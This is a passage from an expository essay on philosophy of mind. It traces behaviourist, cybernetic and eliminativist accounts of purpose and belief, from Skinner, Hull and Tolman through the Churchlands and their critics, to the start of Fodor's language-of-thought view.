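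Skinner's own explanations relied on reinforcement. If food follows something a hungry animal does, the animal is more likely to do it again when hungry, and Skinner called a consequence with this effect a reinforcer. A person who escapes the hot sun by moving under cover is more likely to do so next time. On this account, a person wants something if she acts to get it when the occasion arises, and she acts that way because similar acts have succeeded before. Any feeling that goes with it is a by-product. The woman takes her umbrella because umbrellas have kept her dry under skies like this one. The dryness that explains her action is in the past, like the pumping of ancestral hearts in the selected-effects account.

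It is less clear how Skinner could explain why someone takes an umbrella for the first time because she has just read a forecast. He would have to find a similar act that once had a good result, and he could always find one because nothing limits what counts as similar. The linguist Noam Chomsky had made this kind of objection since the 1950s. In his review of Skinner's book, published on chomsky.info (1971), he called its speculations "devoid of scientific content" and blamed the arbitrary limits Skinner had placed on research.

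### Hull's robot

Clark Hull took up behaviourism after hearing the German psychologist Kurt Koffka argue against it. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024), Hull arranged for Koffka to visit Wisconsin for a year, and Koffka spent most of his time there attacking Watson. Hull concluded that Watson had not made as good a case for behaviourism as the facts allowed, and decided to make a better case himself.

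In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), Hull advised psychologists to think of an animal, from time to time, as "a completely self-maintaining robot" built of materials as unlike themselves as possible. He thought that studying rats was not enough of a safeguard, because a psychologist soon imagines what he would do if he were the rat, and then relies on his knowledge of himself instead of on stated laws. He is less tempted to do this with a robot. Hull added that putting an entelechy inside a robot would not solve the problem of designing it, because someone would then have to design the entelechy. New World Encyclopedia's *Clark L. Hull* mentions that he had already cited real machines in this argument, against Driesch.

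Hull insisted in the same book that purposive acts are genuine, and he hoped to deduce them from simpler laws that don't mention purpose. This would reduce purpose rather than eliminate it. He explained expectation in this way. A rat that has often eaten at the end of a maze begins to lick and salivate before it gets there. These small movements cause sensations in its mouth, and over many trials its running becomes connected to those sensations. Hull could agree that the rat runs because it expects food, and add that the expectation is just an early fragment of eating.

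Imagining a robot helps guard against careless explanation. But it can't show what is inside a rat, since an engineer who wanted a robot to find food might well give it a map.

### Rats that learned without food

Edward Tolman, who also called himself a behaviourist, thought rats do have something like a map. In 1930 he and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with fourteen choice points, one trial a day for seventeen days, and counted each turn into a blind alley as an error. The first group found food at the end every day, and their errors fell steadily. The second group never found any food and improved only a little. The third group found none for ten days and then found food on day 11.

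If rats learn the right turns only when food follows, the third group should have done about as well on day 12 as the first group did on day 2, because each group had by then eaten in the maze once. Instead, the third group's errors dropped overnight to about the level of the rats that had eaten every day. *Tell me why*, a review of research on memory, adds that they went on to run even faster. UCF Pressbooks, a teaching site, reports more than 15 errors a trial for the never-fed rats. That seems high for a maze with fourteen choice points and may reflect a change of scale, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the absolute numbers.

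Tolman concluded that the third group had been learning the layout all along but had no reason to show it until there was food to reach. He called this latent learning, meaning learning that does not show in behaviour (Ormrod, 2008).

Behaviourists had several replies. One was that the unfed rats did get a reward, since getting out of the maze is pleasant enough to teach them something. Hull's later theory, published in 1952, made room for this. In simplified form, it holds that

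E = H × D × K,

where E is the strength of the tendency to make a response, H is the strength of the habit, D is the drive, such as hunger, and K is the incentive, which depends on the size of the reward. Even a slight reward builds up the habit if it comes often enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after ten days the habit of turning correctly has a strength of 0.6 and the habit of entering the blind alley 0.4, and that D is 1. If K is only 0.1, the two tendencies are 0.06 and 0.04, and small variations from moment to moment will often send the rat the wrong way. Food raises K to 1. The tendencies are now 0.6 and 0.4, far enough apart that the rat usually turns correctly, although its habits have hardly changed.

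Others suggested that rats tire of blind alleys. In *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, Jonson (1957) tested a version of this idea in which rats avoid the alleys they have tired of and so get more practice on the true path. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found that some still wrongly presented the latent learning experiments as proof that learning needs no reinforcement and that behaviourists could not explain the results.

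Jensen is right that the experiment doesn't refute reinforcement, but Hull's reply gives up much of what Watson wanted. On day 12 the rats' running improved before they reached the food, so finding it the day before must have changed something in them, and K has to stand for that change. They had also acquired habits that barely showed in how they ran. Any good explanation of the experiment needs states inside the rat, whether or not one of them should be called an expectation.

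The evidence for a map is weaker. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues trained 56 rats to follow a winding path to food, then blocked the path and offered a fan of new ones. The most popular choice led roughly straight towards the food. But a lamp stood behind the food, so the rats may have headed for the light. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of this experiment and its successors, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence that rats take such shortcuts.

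### Purpose as negative feedback

Cybernetics, the second attempt to fit psychology to physics, came out of military engineering. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces it to wartime work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth proposed to study machines and animals in the same way, by their inputs and outputs (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). They called behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, and called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. The movement of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful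 in this sense. A clock's maker had a purpose, but the clock's movement is not purposeful because it is not directed to any final condition.

They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague. Their more exact idea was negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour of this kind. One of their examples is a machine that chases a moving light. Suppose it has a light cell on each side. If the light is to the left, the left cell receives more of it, and the difference between the cells turns the machine left. The difference shrinks as the machine turns, and the turning stops when both cells receive the same amount. If the light moves, the machine turns again.

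Let eₙ be the angle between the machine's heading and the light after n corrections, and suppose that each correction turns the machine by k times the error. Then, for a light that stays still,

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − k)eₙ.

If k is 0.5 and the machine starts 20 degrees off, the error falls to 10 degrees, then 5, then 2.5. If k is 1.5, the machine overshoots each time, but by less and less. If k is 2.5, the error goes from 20 degrees on one side to 30 on the other, then to 45 on the first side, and keeps growing, so the machine misses. The error shrinks toward zero only if k is between 0 and 2.

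Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, do something very similar. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets near, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

Each turn of the machine depends on the light striking its cells at that moment. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought that teleology had lost credibility mainly because people had defined it to include a cause that comes after its effect, and that scientists had wrongly rejected purpose along with it.

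Fast movements fit the scheme less well. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for any signal from the frog to correct the strike midway. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed this as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it. Presumably they thought the snake's sight of the frog before the strike was a sufficient signal.

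### The man with no matches

In October 1950, Philosophy of Science published a critique by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder. Taylor thought the definition of purpose was far too broad, because almost everything that happens ends in some condition that has a definite relation to something else. A clock that breaks down at the stroke of midnight supplies its own energy and reaches such a condition, but breaking down wasn't its purpose. Requiring negative feedback excludes the clock but still admits a thermostat. Taylor held that behaviour is purposeful only if the agent wants something and does what it believes will bring it about, as in the umbrella case.

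He also objected that people pursue goals that don't exist. A man may feel in his pocket for matches he has left at home. No signal comes from the matches, and he never reaches a final condition in relation to them, yet he is looking for them.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. They were willing to say that machines have purposes. They argued that if a car is chasing a man to run him down, an observer should analyse its behaviour the same way whether a driver or a set of instruments is steering. They held that purpose is useful in science only if an observer can recognise it from the act, without speculating about what is inside the thing that acts.

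This is a fair answer to the first objection, which depends largely on how odd it sounds to credit a thermostat with a purpose. It doesn't help much with the example of the matches. A man who feels for matches in an empty pocket may move exactly like a man who feels for his keys. An observer could usually find out which he wants by offering him a box of matches and seeing whether he stops. But this would show only what he was disposed to do, and something in him must make him differ from the man looking for his keys.

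An engineer would say that a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a goal of 20 degrees, even in a room that never gets above 15, because that is the setting. But the setting is inside the thermostat, and Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined their method as leaving out internal organisation. According to a text from Living Control Systems, the early cyberneticists never made clear how such systems represent a purpose or where it comes from.

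### Charles Taylor's test

In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor asked what kind of law explains behaviour. Under a teleological law, in his sense, an action occurs whenever it is required for a certain goal. This isn't mysterious, since an onlooker can often see from the present situation what the goal requires. The important question is whether the law is basic or follows from other laws that don't mention goals.

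The light-chasing machine obeys a teleological law that it turns whichever way it must to face the light. This law is derived, because anyone who knows the circuit can deduce it and predict when it will fail. For example, the machine will go round in circles if someone covers one of its cells. Taylor argued that behaviourists had not managed a similar derivation for animals, and he cited experiments on latent learning among the evidence. He thought that the laws of animal and human action might be teleological even at the most basic level, and that only research could settle the question.

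The physiologist Denis Noble objected in 1967 that every situation in which a goal requires an action can also be described without mentioning the goal, so investigators can always find a correlation that doesn't involve purposes. Taylor can answer that a long list of such correlations is not yet a law. A more serious difficulty is that the failure of Hull's derivation is weak evidence that no better one exists. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, that fire when the rat is in a particular place. Hull didn't know about such cells, which could be part of a mechanism for what Tolman described.

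Scientists could derive the laws of action without eliminating purposes. Physicists stopped thinking that light has an aim once they had derived the principle of least time, but Hull expected to derive purposive behaviour and still call it genuine. Hull's case is the better one, because a rat corrects its errors, as the light-chasing machine does, and a ray of light does not.

Paul and Patricia Churchland share the behaviourists' distrust of everyday mental terms, but they don't want to ban inner states. Skinner looked for the causes of behaviour in the environment, while the Churchlands look for them inside the head. Folk psychology also puts them there, but the Churchlands argue that it describes them wrongly. Where Skinner would explain the umbrella by the woman's past experience of rain, they would explain it by the present state of her brain, in terms that may include nothing like a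 belief. They can therefore accept that something inside Tolman's rats changed on day 11 and still doubt that "the rat expects food" describes it correctly.

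## The Churchlands' case that folk psychology is a false theory

Paul Churchland raised the same doubt about people in his 1981 paper. He argued that "she believes it will rain" belongs to an empirical theory, and that this theory has done badly by the standards scientists apply to other theories. He then rejected two defences that would protect it from the evidence. Patricia Churchland reached similar conclusions through neuroscience, and she gave the best-known reply to critics who think that denying beliefs exist is incoherent.

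### Propositions in place of numbers

Many readers resist the idea that folk psychology is a theory. Churchland replied that common sense has contained theories before. People once took it for granted that a moving object stops when nothing pushes it, and that the heavens turn every day. He suspected we recognise these as theories only because they are old and obviously false.

Paul Churchland's main evidence that folk psychology is a theory was that its laws resemble those of physics. A physicist who knows the force on a stone and the stone's mass divides the first number by the second to find its acceleration. Similarly, a law of folk psychology says that people who fear that something will happen want it not to happen. A mother who knows her boy fears that the dog will bite negates that proposition and concludes that he wants the dog not to bite.

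Churchland called expressions such as "has a mass of n" numerical attitudes to bring out the likeness. The likeness accounts for the form of the laws, but it doesn't explain how the boy's fear, unlike a stone's mass, can be mistaken.

If folk psychology is a theory, a word such as "belief" gets its meaning from the laws in which it appears. Churchland thought this solved the old problem of how we know that other people have minds. We suppose that they have beliefs because this explains their behavior better than the alternatives do, and a Martian with a different psychology could reach the same conclusion about us. He also held that introspection is a learned habit of applying the theory's concepts to oneself. A person who feels certain that she has beliefs may therefore be wrong, just as the ancients were wrong when they felt certain that they saw the heavens turn.

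Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, accepted that folk psychology is a theory but distinguished two parts of it. The first consists of laws such as the one about fear. These laws only describe what happens if someone fears something, so they would hold even if nobody had ever feared anything. The second is the claim that people have the fears and beliefs we attribute to them, which Horgan and Woodward took Churchland to be attacking.

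### Sleep, memory and the fly ball

Churchland admitted that people predict one another remarkably well, but asked readers to consider what folk psychology can't explain. It offers almost no account of why people spend a third of their lives asleep. It is equally unhelpful about mental illness, differences in intelligence, visual illusions, and how a fielder runs to where a ball will land.

Paul Churchland thought learning was a particularly serious problem for folk psychology. He argued that learning can't consist only of forming and storing beliefs, because babies must learn how to do that before they can do it. The argument assumes that this ability is learned, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor denied. But infants and animals clearly learn a great deal without language, and Churchland pointed out that this is by far the most common kind of learning.

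In reply, Horgan and Woodward argued that nobody can tell in advance how much a theory ought to explain. Critics once demanded that theories of optics account for facts about vision that belong to physiology or psychology, and this held optics back. Others complained that Lavoisier's chemistry, which dealt with how metals form compounds, didn't explain why metals are shiny. People use folk psychology mainly to explain ordinary actions, and sleep or muscular coordination may have a very different kind of explanation.

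This is convincing for sleep and the fly ball, but less so for memory and learning, because people use folk psychology to talk about both. The woman took her umbrella partly because she remembered the forecast, so we might reasonably hope that folk psychology would give some account of remembering. Horgan and Woodward's second reply helps here. They point out that cognitive psychologists have developed detailed theories of memory and learning using concepts recognisably like belief. An eliminativist can still ask whether the states in these theories are enough like beliefs for the theories to count in folk psychology's favour. Churchland conceded that the gaps don't show that folk psychology is false, but he thought they showed that it is superficial.

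Defenders of folk psychology also argue from its successes. They say the best explanation of how well people predict one another is that folk psychology is roughly true and beliefs really exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Patricia Kitcher's 1984 paper "In Defense of Intentional Psychology" among several works that argue this way. The Churchlands answered that people overrate a familiar theory because they overlook its failures, and may not see how bad it is until they have another. They gave as examples vitalism and phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off.

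Paul Churchland suspected that much of folk psychology's success comes from applying it selectively and forcing actions to fit. That is a danger when people explain an action afterwards, since they can usually find some belief and desire to match it. It is less of a danger in prediction, because a prediction can fail. If two strangers arrange by letter to meet under a station clock at noon next month, each can predict where the other will be, and either could turn out to be wrong. Successful predictions don't prove that beliefs exist, because false theories sometimes predict well. But chemists gave up phlogiston when they had a better theory, and nobody can yet predict the meeting from the state of anyone's brain.

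### Twenty-five centuries without progress

The second count is folk psychology's history, which Churchland described as one of retreat. People once thought the wind could be angry and the river generous, and they made sacrifices to influence the gods' moods. Over the last two or three thousand years, they have come to apply it literally only to the higher animals, including themselves. Even there, he argued, it has hardly improved. We explain one another much as the Greeks did, and hardly better than Sophocles. A perfect theory might not need to change, but he thought one with so many gaps should have made some progress in twenty-five centuries.

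Folk psychology's retreat may not be a bad sign. Pleading with the wind did not improve the weather, but pleading with neighbours sometimes gets help, so people who gave up only the first were learning where folk psychology works.

Horgan and Woodward doubted that folk psychology had stagnated. They suggested that Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to explain actions by lasting character traits, as Jane Austen did, while people in the twentieth century more often pointed to the situation. Psychologists had found evidence that situational explanations are more accurate, so this change would count as progress. People had also become more willing to explain actions by unconscious beliefs and motives.

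They also questioned whether progress was the right test. Someone who explains why her friend took an umbrella is, like a detective or a historian, using general laws rather than trying to discover new ones. People have judged for thousands of years that a rock broke a pot, or that a camel died for lack of water. These judgements have not progressed either, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are probably false.

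According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, eliminativists reply that folk physics, folk biology and folk theories of disease all turned out badly wrong. They argue that the mind is harder to understand than any of these subjects, so it would be surprising if people had got it right at the first attempt.

Each side has good examples, but of different things. The judgement that the rock broke the pot has survived every change in the theory of matter because it mentions only a rock and a pot, which anyone can see. Later physics abandoned the impetus that people once supposed a thrown stone carried with it. If the woman's belief is a hidden cause with a definite nature, as impetus was supposed to be, the poor record of folk theories is some reason to doubt that it exists. That record matters much less if saying that she believed it would rain commits her friend to much less than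 a hidden cause of that kind.

### No place among the other sciences

Churchland thought folk psychology did worst on the third count. Scientists can combine physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience into one connected account of how human beings are built and behave. Beliefs and desires play no part in this account. This reminded him of how alchemy must have looked while modern chemistry was taking shape.

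Folk psychology would join the other sciences if it reduced to neuroscience. Horgan and Woodward quote a 1979 book in which Churchland describes an ideal reduction. First, rules pair the old theory's terms with expressions in the new theory that can replace them. Second, the old theory's main laws, when translated by these rules, follow from the new theory. For a gas, one rule pairs temperature with the average kinetic energy of the molecules, and the laws relating temperature to pressure then follow from the mechanics of moving particles. A similar rule for "believes that it will rain" would need an expression from neuroscience that applied to everyone who believes it.

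Horgan and Woodward agreed that no such reduction is likely, since people developed folk psychology long before there was any neuroscience. But they denied that this counts against the existence of beliefs. They appealed to the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that each particular mental event is a particular brain event, but that no strict laws link kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. The woman's belief that it will rain could be one event in her brain, and a farmer's belief that it will rain could be a quite different event in his. Sales are somewhat similar, in that every sale is a physical event, but handing over coins and tapping a card have little in common physically, and no formula in physics will pick out all the sales.

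If Davidson's view is possible, beliefs could exist and cause actions without reducing to anything in neuroscience. Horgan and Woodward therefore called it a fallacy to infer from irreducibility that folk psychology is probably false, and complained that Churchland never mentioned Davidson. They are right about that inference. Churchland also argued, more cautiously, that a theory with serious gaps might still deserve belief if it fitted well with neighbouring theories, but that folk psychology doesn't. Davidson's view doesn't supply that fit. Someone who believed in demons could also say that each case of possession is some event in the brain, and that no laws link the two kinds of event, but this wouldn't make demons more credible. The case for beliefs therefore has to rest on how well they explain what people do.

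### Mercury as a functional state

Functionalists agreed that folk psychology wouldn't reduce to neuroscience but didn't see this as a problem, because they define a belief by its causal role and not by what it is made of. Churchland replied that an alchemist could have defended alchemy in the same way.

In his simplified version, alchemists explained the properties of substances by four spirits: mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac. The spirit of mercury made metals shiny and allowed them to melt, and sulphur gave them some of their other features. The alchemists had limited success with their materials, which he attributed less to the theory than to the skills an apprentice learned from a master. Antoine Lavoisier and John Dalton eventually replaced the theory with a chemistry of elements and atoms.

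Suppose, however, that alchemy had lasted a little longer and had found a clever defender. He explains that to be "ensouled by mercury" is really to be in a functional state. Its definition is a set of dispositions: to reflect light, to melt when heated, and to combine with other matter in the same state. The other spirits are functional states too, and the effects of each depend on which of the others are present. Since many materials can be in these states, alchemy describes a level of organisation that no theory of particles can capture. He can even claim that alchemists know how to make gold, provided that "gold" means anything with enough of the familiar properties. (Churchland saw a parallel with the search for artificial intelligence.)

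This defence might have sounded sensible at the time, but it would have protected a terrible theory. Churchland remarked that one could rescue phlogiston or the four humours of medieval medicine in the same way. So redefining a theory's states by their causal roles can't show that the theory is any good. He added that eliminativists can agree with functionalists that a mind is a matter of abstract organisation, and only deny that folk psychology describes that organisation correctly.

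The alchemist story doesn't show that the case for beliefs is as weak as the case for the spirit of mercury. A piece of metal is in the functional state only if it behaves as the whole theory requires, and few pieces of metal would have done so for long. Jackson and Pettit (1990) defend functionalism on this ground in *In defence of folk psychology*. They point out that folk psychology is radically mistaken about the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs or desires because it doesn't satisfy the theory. They think we have especially strong evidence that people do satisfy it, since a purely functional theory makes no demands on what people are made of. This is a good reply if the laws of folk psychology hold of people, at least roughly, but the functionalist is then relying on the success of those laws as well as on a functional definition.

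In *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?*, Patricia Churchland (1995) also answered the argument that different materials could play the same role. Organisms elsewhere in the universe might pass on their traits by something other than DNA. If Francis Crick and James Watson had abandoned their work for that reason, biologists would have lost an excellent explanation of heredity on Earth. Neuroscientists could likewise explain a mental capacity in human brains, even if Martians had the same capacity but were made of different material. Her reply removes one reason to think that beliefs can't reduce to brain states, so it helps identity theorists at least as much as eliminativists.

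### Norms of reason and the gas law

The other defence is that folk psychology describes how people ought to think. If someone believes that the shop closes at five and that it is now six, she ought to conclude that the shop is closed. People who fail to draw such conclusions are being irrational, and on this view they don't refute folk psychology any more than a bad player refutes the rules of chess. Several philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, had argued on these grounds that no theory of how neurons work could replace folk psychology.

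Churchland answered by comparing the gas law with the law that people believe what follows from their other beliefs, barring confusion, distraction and so on. If a gas has pressure P and volume V and its quantity is μ, then its temperature is

T = PV/μR,

where R is a constant, barring very high pressure or density. For example, one mole of gas at a pressure of 100,000 pascals in a volume of 0.025 cubic metres has a temperature of about 301 kelvin, or nearly 28 degrees Celsius. The law depends on arithmetic, but nobody thinks that the gas is obeying a rule of good arithmetic. The psychological law depends on logic in the same way, and he saw no more reason to treat it as a rule of good reasoning.

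Paul Churchland thought that norms come in only because we value most of the patterns that folk psychology describes, and we don't value all of them. For example, according to one of its laws, someone who wants a thing with all her heart and learns that she won't get it is shattered, unless she is unusually strong. Few people would recommend this as an ideal. The laws about reasoning also describe only a very modest rationality, well short of what a working scientist or even a lively child displays.

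The comparison doesn't explain why physicists correct the law when a gas under high pressure departs from it, but friends correct the person when she believes that the shop is closed and sets off to buy milk there. Churchland can say that they correct her because they value consistency. Even if that explanation is incomplete, folk psychology can include norms and still be false. Medieval doctors thought that the humours ought to be in balance, but later doctors found that there were no such humours. Churchland expected people to go on judging some ways of thinking better than others, but in terms that neuroscientists would supply. He said little about what those terms would be.

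### What might replace folk psychology

Churchland described three possible futures to make elimination easier to imagine. In the first, neuroscientists describe a person's state by something like solid shapes in a space of four or five dimensions, and discover the laws by which these shapes change. Any sentence the person would agree to is only a one-dimensional projection of such a shape, as a shadow is a projection of an object. The Churchlands' later idea of activation spaces is a more definite version of this. In the second, people learn a new kind of language, better suited to the brain, whose strings are neither true nor false. They stop using ordinary languages within two generations, and stop attributing propositional attitudes to one another.

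Churchland based the third future on the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, which he estimated to contain about 200 million fibres. If each fibre could be in either of two states every second, the bundle would carry at least 200 million bits a second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. He imagined engineers building a similar link between different people's brains, so that they would no longer need to speak.

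Only the first of these stories describes a discovery that there are no beliefs. People with linked brains might just have better ways of sharing what they believe. The first story can also be read differently. Churchland allowed that the sentences, as shadows of the shapes behind them, would carry significant information about those shapes. Someone might then say that "she believes it will rain" had always been a crude description of a real state. Churchland called it elimination because the real laws would apply to the shapes and not to anything like beliefs.

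Patricia Churchland's book *Neurophilosophy* (1986) described a different way the change might happen. She argued that psychologists and neuroscientists develop their theories together and use each to correct the other. In the 1995 article, Churchland recommended working at every level at once, from molecules to behaviour, and said that neuroscientists would be silly to ignore psychology. She also insisted that a network of neurons can do things that no single neuron can, such as recognise a face, so scientists will always need descriptions at a higher level than the cell.

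Her examples range from concepts that were abandoned to concepts that were revised. Scientists once explained heat by a fluid called caloric, an idea they found useful for a time before deciding that the fluid did not exist. Gregor Mendel's "factor" became the gene, a concept biologists revised when they learned about DNA. The concept of sleep also survived, but researchers used recordings of the brain's electrical activity to divide sleep into several stages that differ in important ways. She thought psychologists and neuroscientists were already revising the categories of memory and attention.

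This makes it harder to predict what will happen to the concept of belief. The 1981 paper compared current folk psychology with a completed neuroscience. But if psychologists keep revising their theories in response to neuroscience, the psychology that neuroscientists finally try to reduce won't be today's. It may reduce quite smoothly because psychologists will already have made the difficult changes. Whether beliefs exist would then depend on how much of the original concept of belief remained.

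### Cognitive suicide and vital spirit

Many critics think that they can dismiss eliminativism without waiting for any of this, because an eliminativist refutes herself as soon as she states her view. Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism About Content*, quotes Lynne Rudder Baker's phrase "cognitive suicide" for what she is supposed to have committed. (Baker's book defending belief appeared in 1987.) In its simplest form, the argument runs as follows:

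- The eliminativist sincerely says, "There are no beliefs."
- So she believes that there are no beliefs.
- So there is at least one belief, and her view is incoherent.

The problem is in the second step. "There are no beliefs" is not a contradiction, and a world without beliefs is at least conceivable. To get from her words to a belief, the critic has to assume that nobody can sincerely say something without believing it. That assumption is part of folk psychology, which the eliminativist rejects.

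Paul Churchland discussed a version of the self-refutation objection that concerns meaning. It holds that an eliminativist's statement is just noise unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate, so if eliminativism were true, nobody could state it. He replied that the critic has assumed a theory of meaning that depends on folk psychology, and that someone who runs into the contradiction could just as well give up that theory as give up eliminativism. He then borrowed a parody of the objection from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people held that living things differ from dead ones by containing a vital spirit. Imagine that someone denies this, and a critic answers that the denial refutes itself. The critic argues that if there is no vital spirit, the speaker has none and must be dead, and since a dead man's words are meaningless noises, his claim can't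 be true.

The parody works because the critic's argument would have refuted somebody who was right, but it doesn't show that the eliminativist is in an equally good position. Anyone could see that the man was alive without having a theory of life, so he could say, "I am alive, whatever life turns out to be." The eliminativist needs to be able to say that she is making a claim, whatever claims turn out to be, and her critics may doubt that anything is left of a claim once beliefs and meanings are removed.

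Devitt distinguishes talking from the folk theory of talking, and expects a good replacement for that theory to separate real speech from gibberish without mentioning beliefs. But he thinks nobody has produced one yet. He argues that eliminativists need both a very strong argument against folk psychology and another way to describe and predict what people do and say, and that none of them has come close to providing either. He concludes that the evidence for beliefs is strong but not conclusive. The self-refutation argument has therefore drawn attention to a large gap in eliminativism, but it gives no reason to think the gap can't be filled.

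### Boghossian's argument about content

In 1990 Paul Boghossian published a stronger argument, which concerns content and doesn't depend on what a speaker must believe. Crispin Wright (1993) sets it out step by step in *Eliminative Materialism: Going Concern or Passing Fancy?*, as an objection to a mild kind of eliminativist who wants to keep talking about beliefs but denies that such talk states facts. Some philosophers take a similar view of morality. They still call theft wrong, but say that this expresses an attitude and doesn't report a fact.

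Boghossian assumed, and Wright agreed, that a person who denies there are facts about the content of beliefs must also deny that there are facts about the meaning of sentences. A sentence's truth-condition is how things must be for it to be true. The mild eliminativist is therefore committed to two claims:

- The phrase "has the truth-condition that it is raining" does not refer to a property.
- A statement about a sentence's truth-condition does not itself have a truth-condition.

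The first claim implies that "true" doesn't refer to a property either, because whether a sentence is true depends partly on its truth-condition. The second appears to imply that it does. On a thin, or "deflationary", notion of truth, to say that "it is raining" is true is just to say that it is raining, and any meaningful statement can be true or false in this sense. So someone who holds that certain meaningful statements are neither must have a more substantial notion in mind, on which "true" refers to a real property.

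Wright accepted both halves of the argument but denied that they conflict. He suggested keeping "true" for the substantial notion of truth and using "correct" for the thin one. Someone who thinks there are no facts about content can then say that statements about rocks are true, while statements about meaning, including those about which sentences are true, are at best correct. The two halves conflict only if whether a sentence is true must be a substantial fact, a view she has already rejected.

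The Churchlands go further than this mild eliminativist, since they think that talk about beliefs is mistaken. Boghossian argued that they can't consistently say so, because if "she believes it will rain" is always false, it must have a truth-condition and therefore content. Devitt replied that an eliminativist who rejects substantial truth will also reject substantial falsity, and so won't use it to state her view. She can just say that there are no beliefs. To explain what is wrong with sentences about beliefs, she might say that the evidence disconfirms them.

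Devitt and Rey (1991), in *Transcending Transcendentalism*, added that she can use the substantial notion to deny that it applies to anything, just as an atheist can use the word "divine" to deny that anything is divine. They reported that Boghossian conceded his original argument had overlooked one way of doing this, but offered new arguments against it. He later included the 1990 paper in his collection *Content and Justification*, and the book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* wished he had returned to the subject in light of what others had written.

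Devitt and Rey seem to have the stronger case in this exchange, though they suspected that the view they were defending, eliminativism about content, is false. They thought its real difficulty is practical. Eliminativists have to explain what people are doing when they talk and argue, without using truth or reference in any substantial sense, and Boghossian's argument shows how much this would involve. An eliminativist who gave up only beliefs and kept the meanings of sentences would have less to explain, but Boghossian and Wright both doubt that this is possible.

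### Elimination or revision

In 1981, after going through the three counts against folk psychology, Paul Churchland concluded that it was "a serious candidate for outright elimination", and added that nobody could insist on more at that stage. A few lines later he called the theory "quite probably a false one". His evidence supports the first claim better than the second. It shows that folk psychology has large gaps and fits poorly with the other sciences, which is a reason to look for something better. But he had no rival theory that could do what folk psychology does, and Horgan and Woodward had a reasonable answer to each count.

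In the 1995 article, Patricia Churchland defined eliminative materialism more mildly, as the hypothesis that materialism is probably true and that many traditional ways of explaining behaviour are probably inadequate. She wrote that it remained to be seen whether the brain contains anything to support the notions of belief and desire "as articulated by modern philosophers", and that she and Paul Churchland thought revision most likely. The couple prefer to call this mixed outcome revisionary materialism. She also said that anyone who denies that there are high-level capacities at all is a straw man.

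The Churchlands still held that experiments could correct everyday psychology and that some of its categories might be abandoned, as caloric was. But the milder definition leaves much less to argue about. Horgan and Woodward also thought that cognitive science and neuroscience might correct parts of folk psychology, and they allowed that it would fail altogether if a radical form of Skinner's behaviourism turned out to be right. They still held that what people say about one another's beliefs is often true. The 1981 forecast implies that the woman with the umbrella never believed it would rain, whereas the later one allows that neuroscientists may describe her state in terms her friend wouldn't recognise and still call it a belief, much as biologists still talk about genes.

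## Three defences of belief: inner cause, pattern and practice

Philosophers who think the woman with the umbrella really believed it would rain disagree about what makes this true. Jerry Fodor held that her belief is a sentence-like state in her brain that helps to cause her movements. Daniel Dennett held that it is part of a pattern in what she does and would do. Others think folk psychology is mainly a skill or a social practice, and only incidentally a theory. The disagreement matters to eliminativists because a discovery in neuroscience that ruled out Fodor's inner sentences might not rule out Dennett's patterns.

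### Sentences in the head

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor began with how well people predict one another's behaviour. In his example, a stranger telephones him from Arizona and asks whether he would like to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor says yes, and that he will be on the three o'clock flight. From those few words the stranger can predict, very probably correctly, where Fodor's body will be several days later, on the other side of the country. Fodor remarked that people cannot predict the weather this well.

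He concluded that folk psychology is roughly true, meaning that people have inner states that are about things, cause behaviour, and mostly follow the laws folk psychology describes. He also thought these states have their effects because of their content. The woman takes her umbrella because her belief is about rain, and a belief about the bus timetable would not have had that effect.

It is hard to see how a belief's being about rain could help to move an arm. Fodor's answer was the language of thought, the hypothesis that the brain stores and manipulates symbols in an inner code. In an example from *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, someone who believes that Clinton is a Democrat stands in a certain computational relation to an inner sentence with that meaning. Someone who hopes that Clinton is a Democrat stands in a different relation to the same sentence. According to the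 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the code is like a language in that its complex symbols consist of simpler ones in a definite arrangement, and the meaning of a complex symbol depends on its parts and their arrangement.

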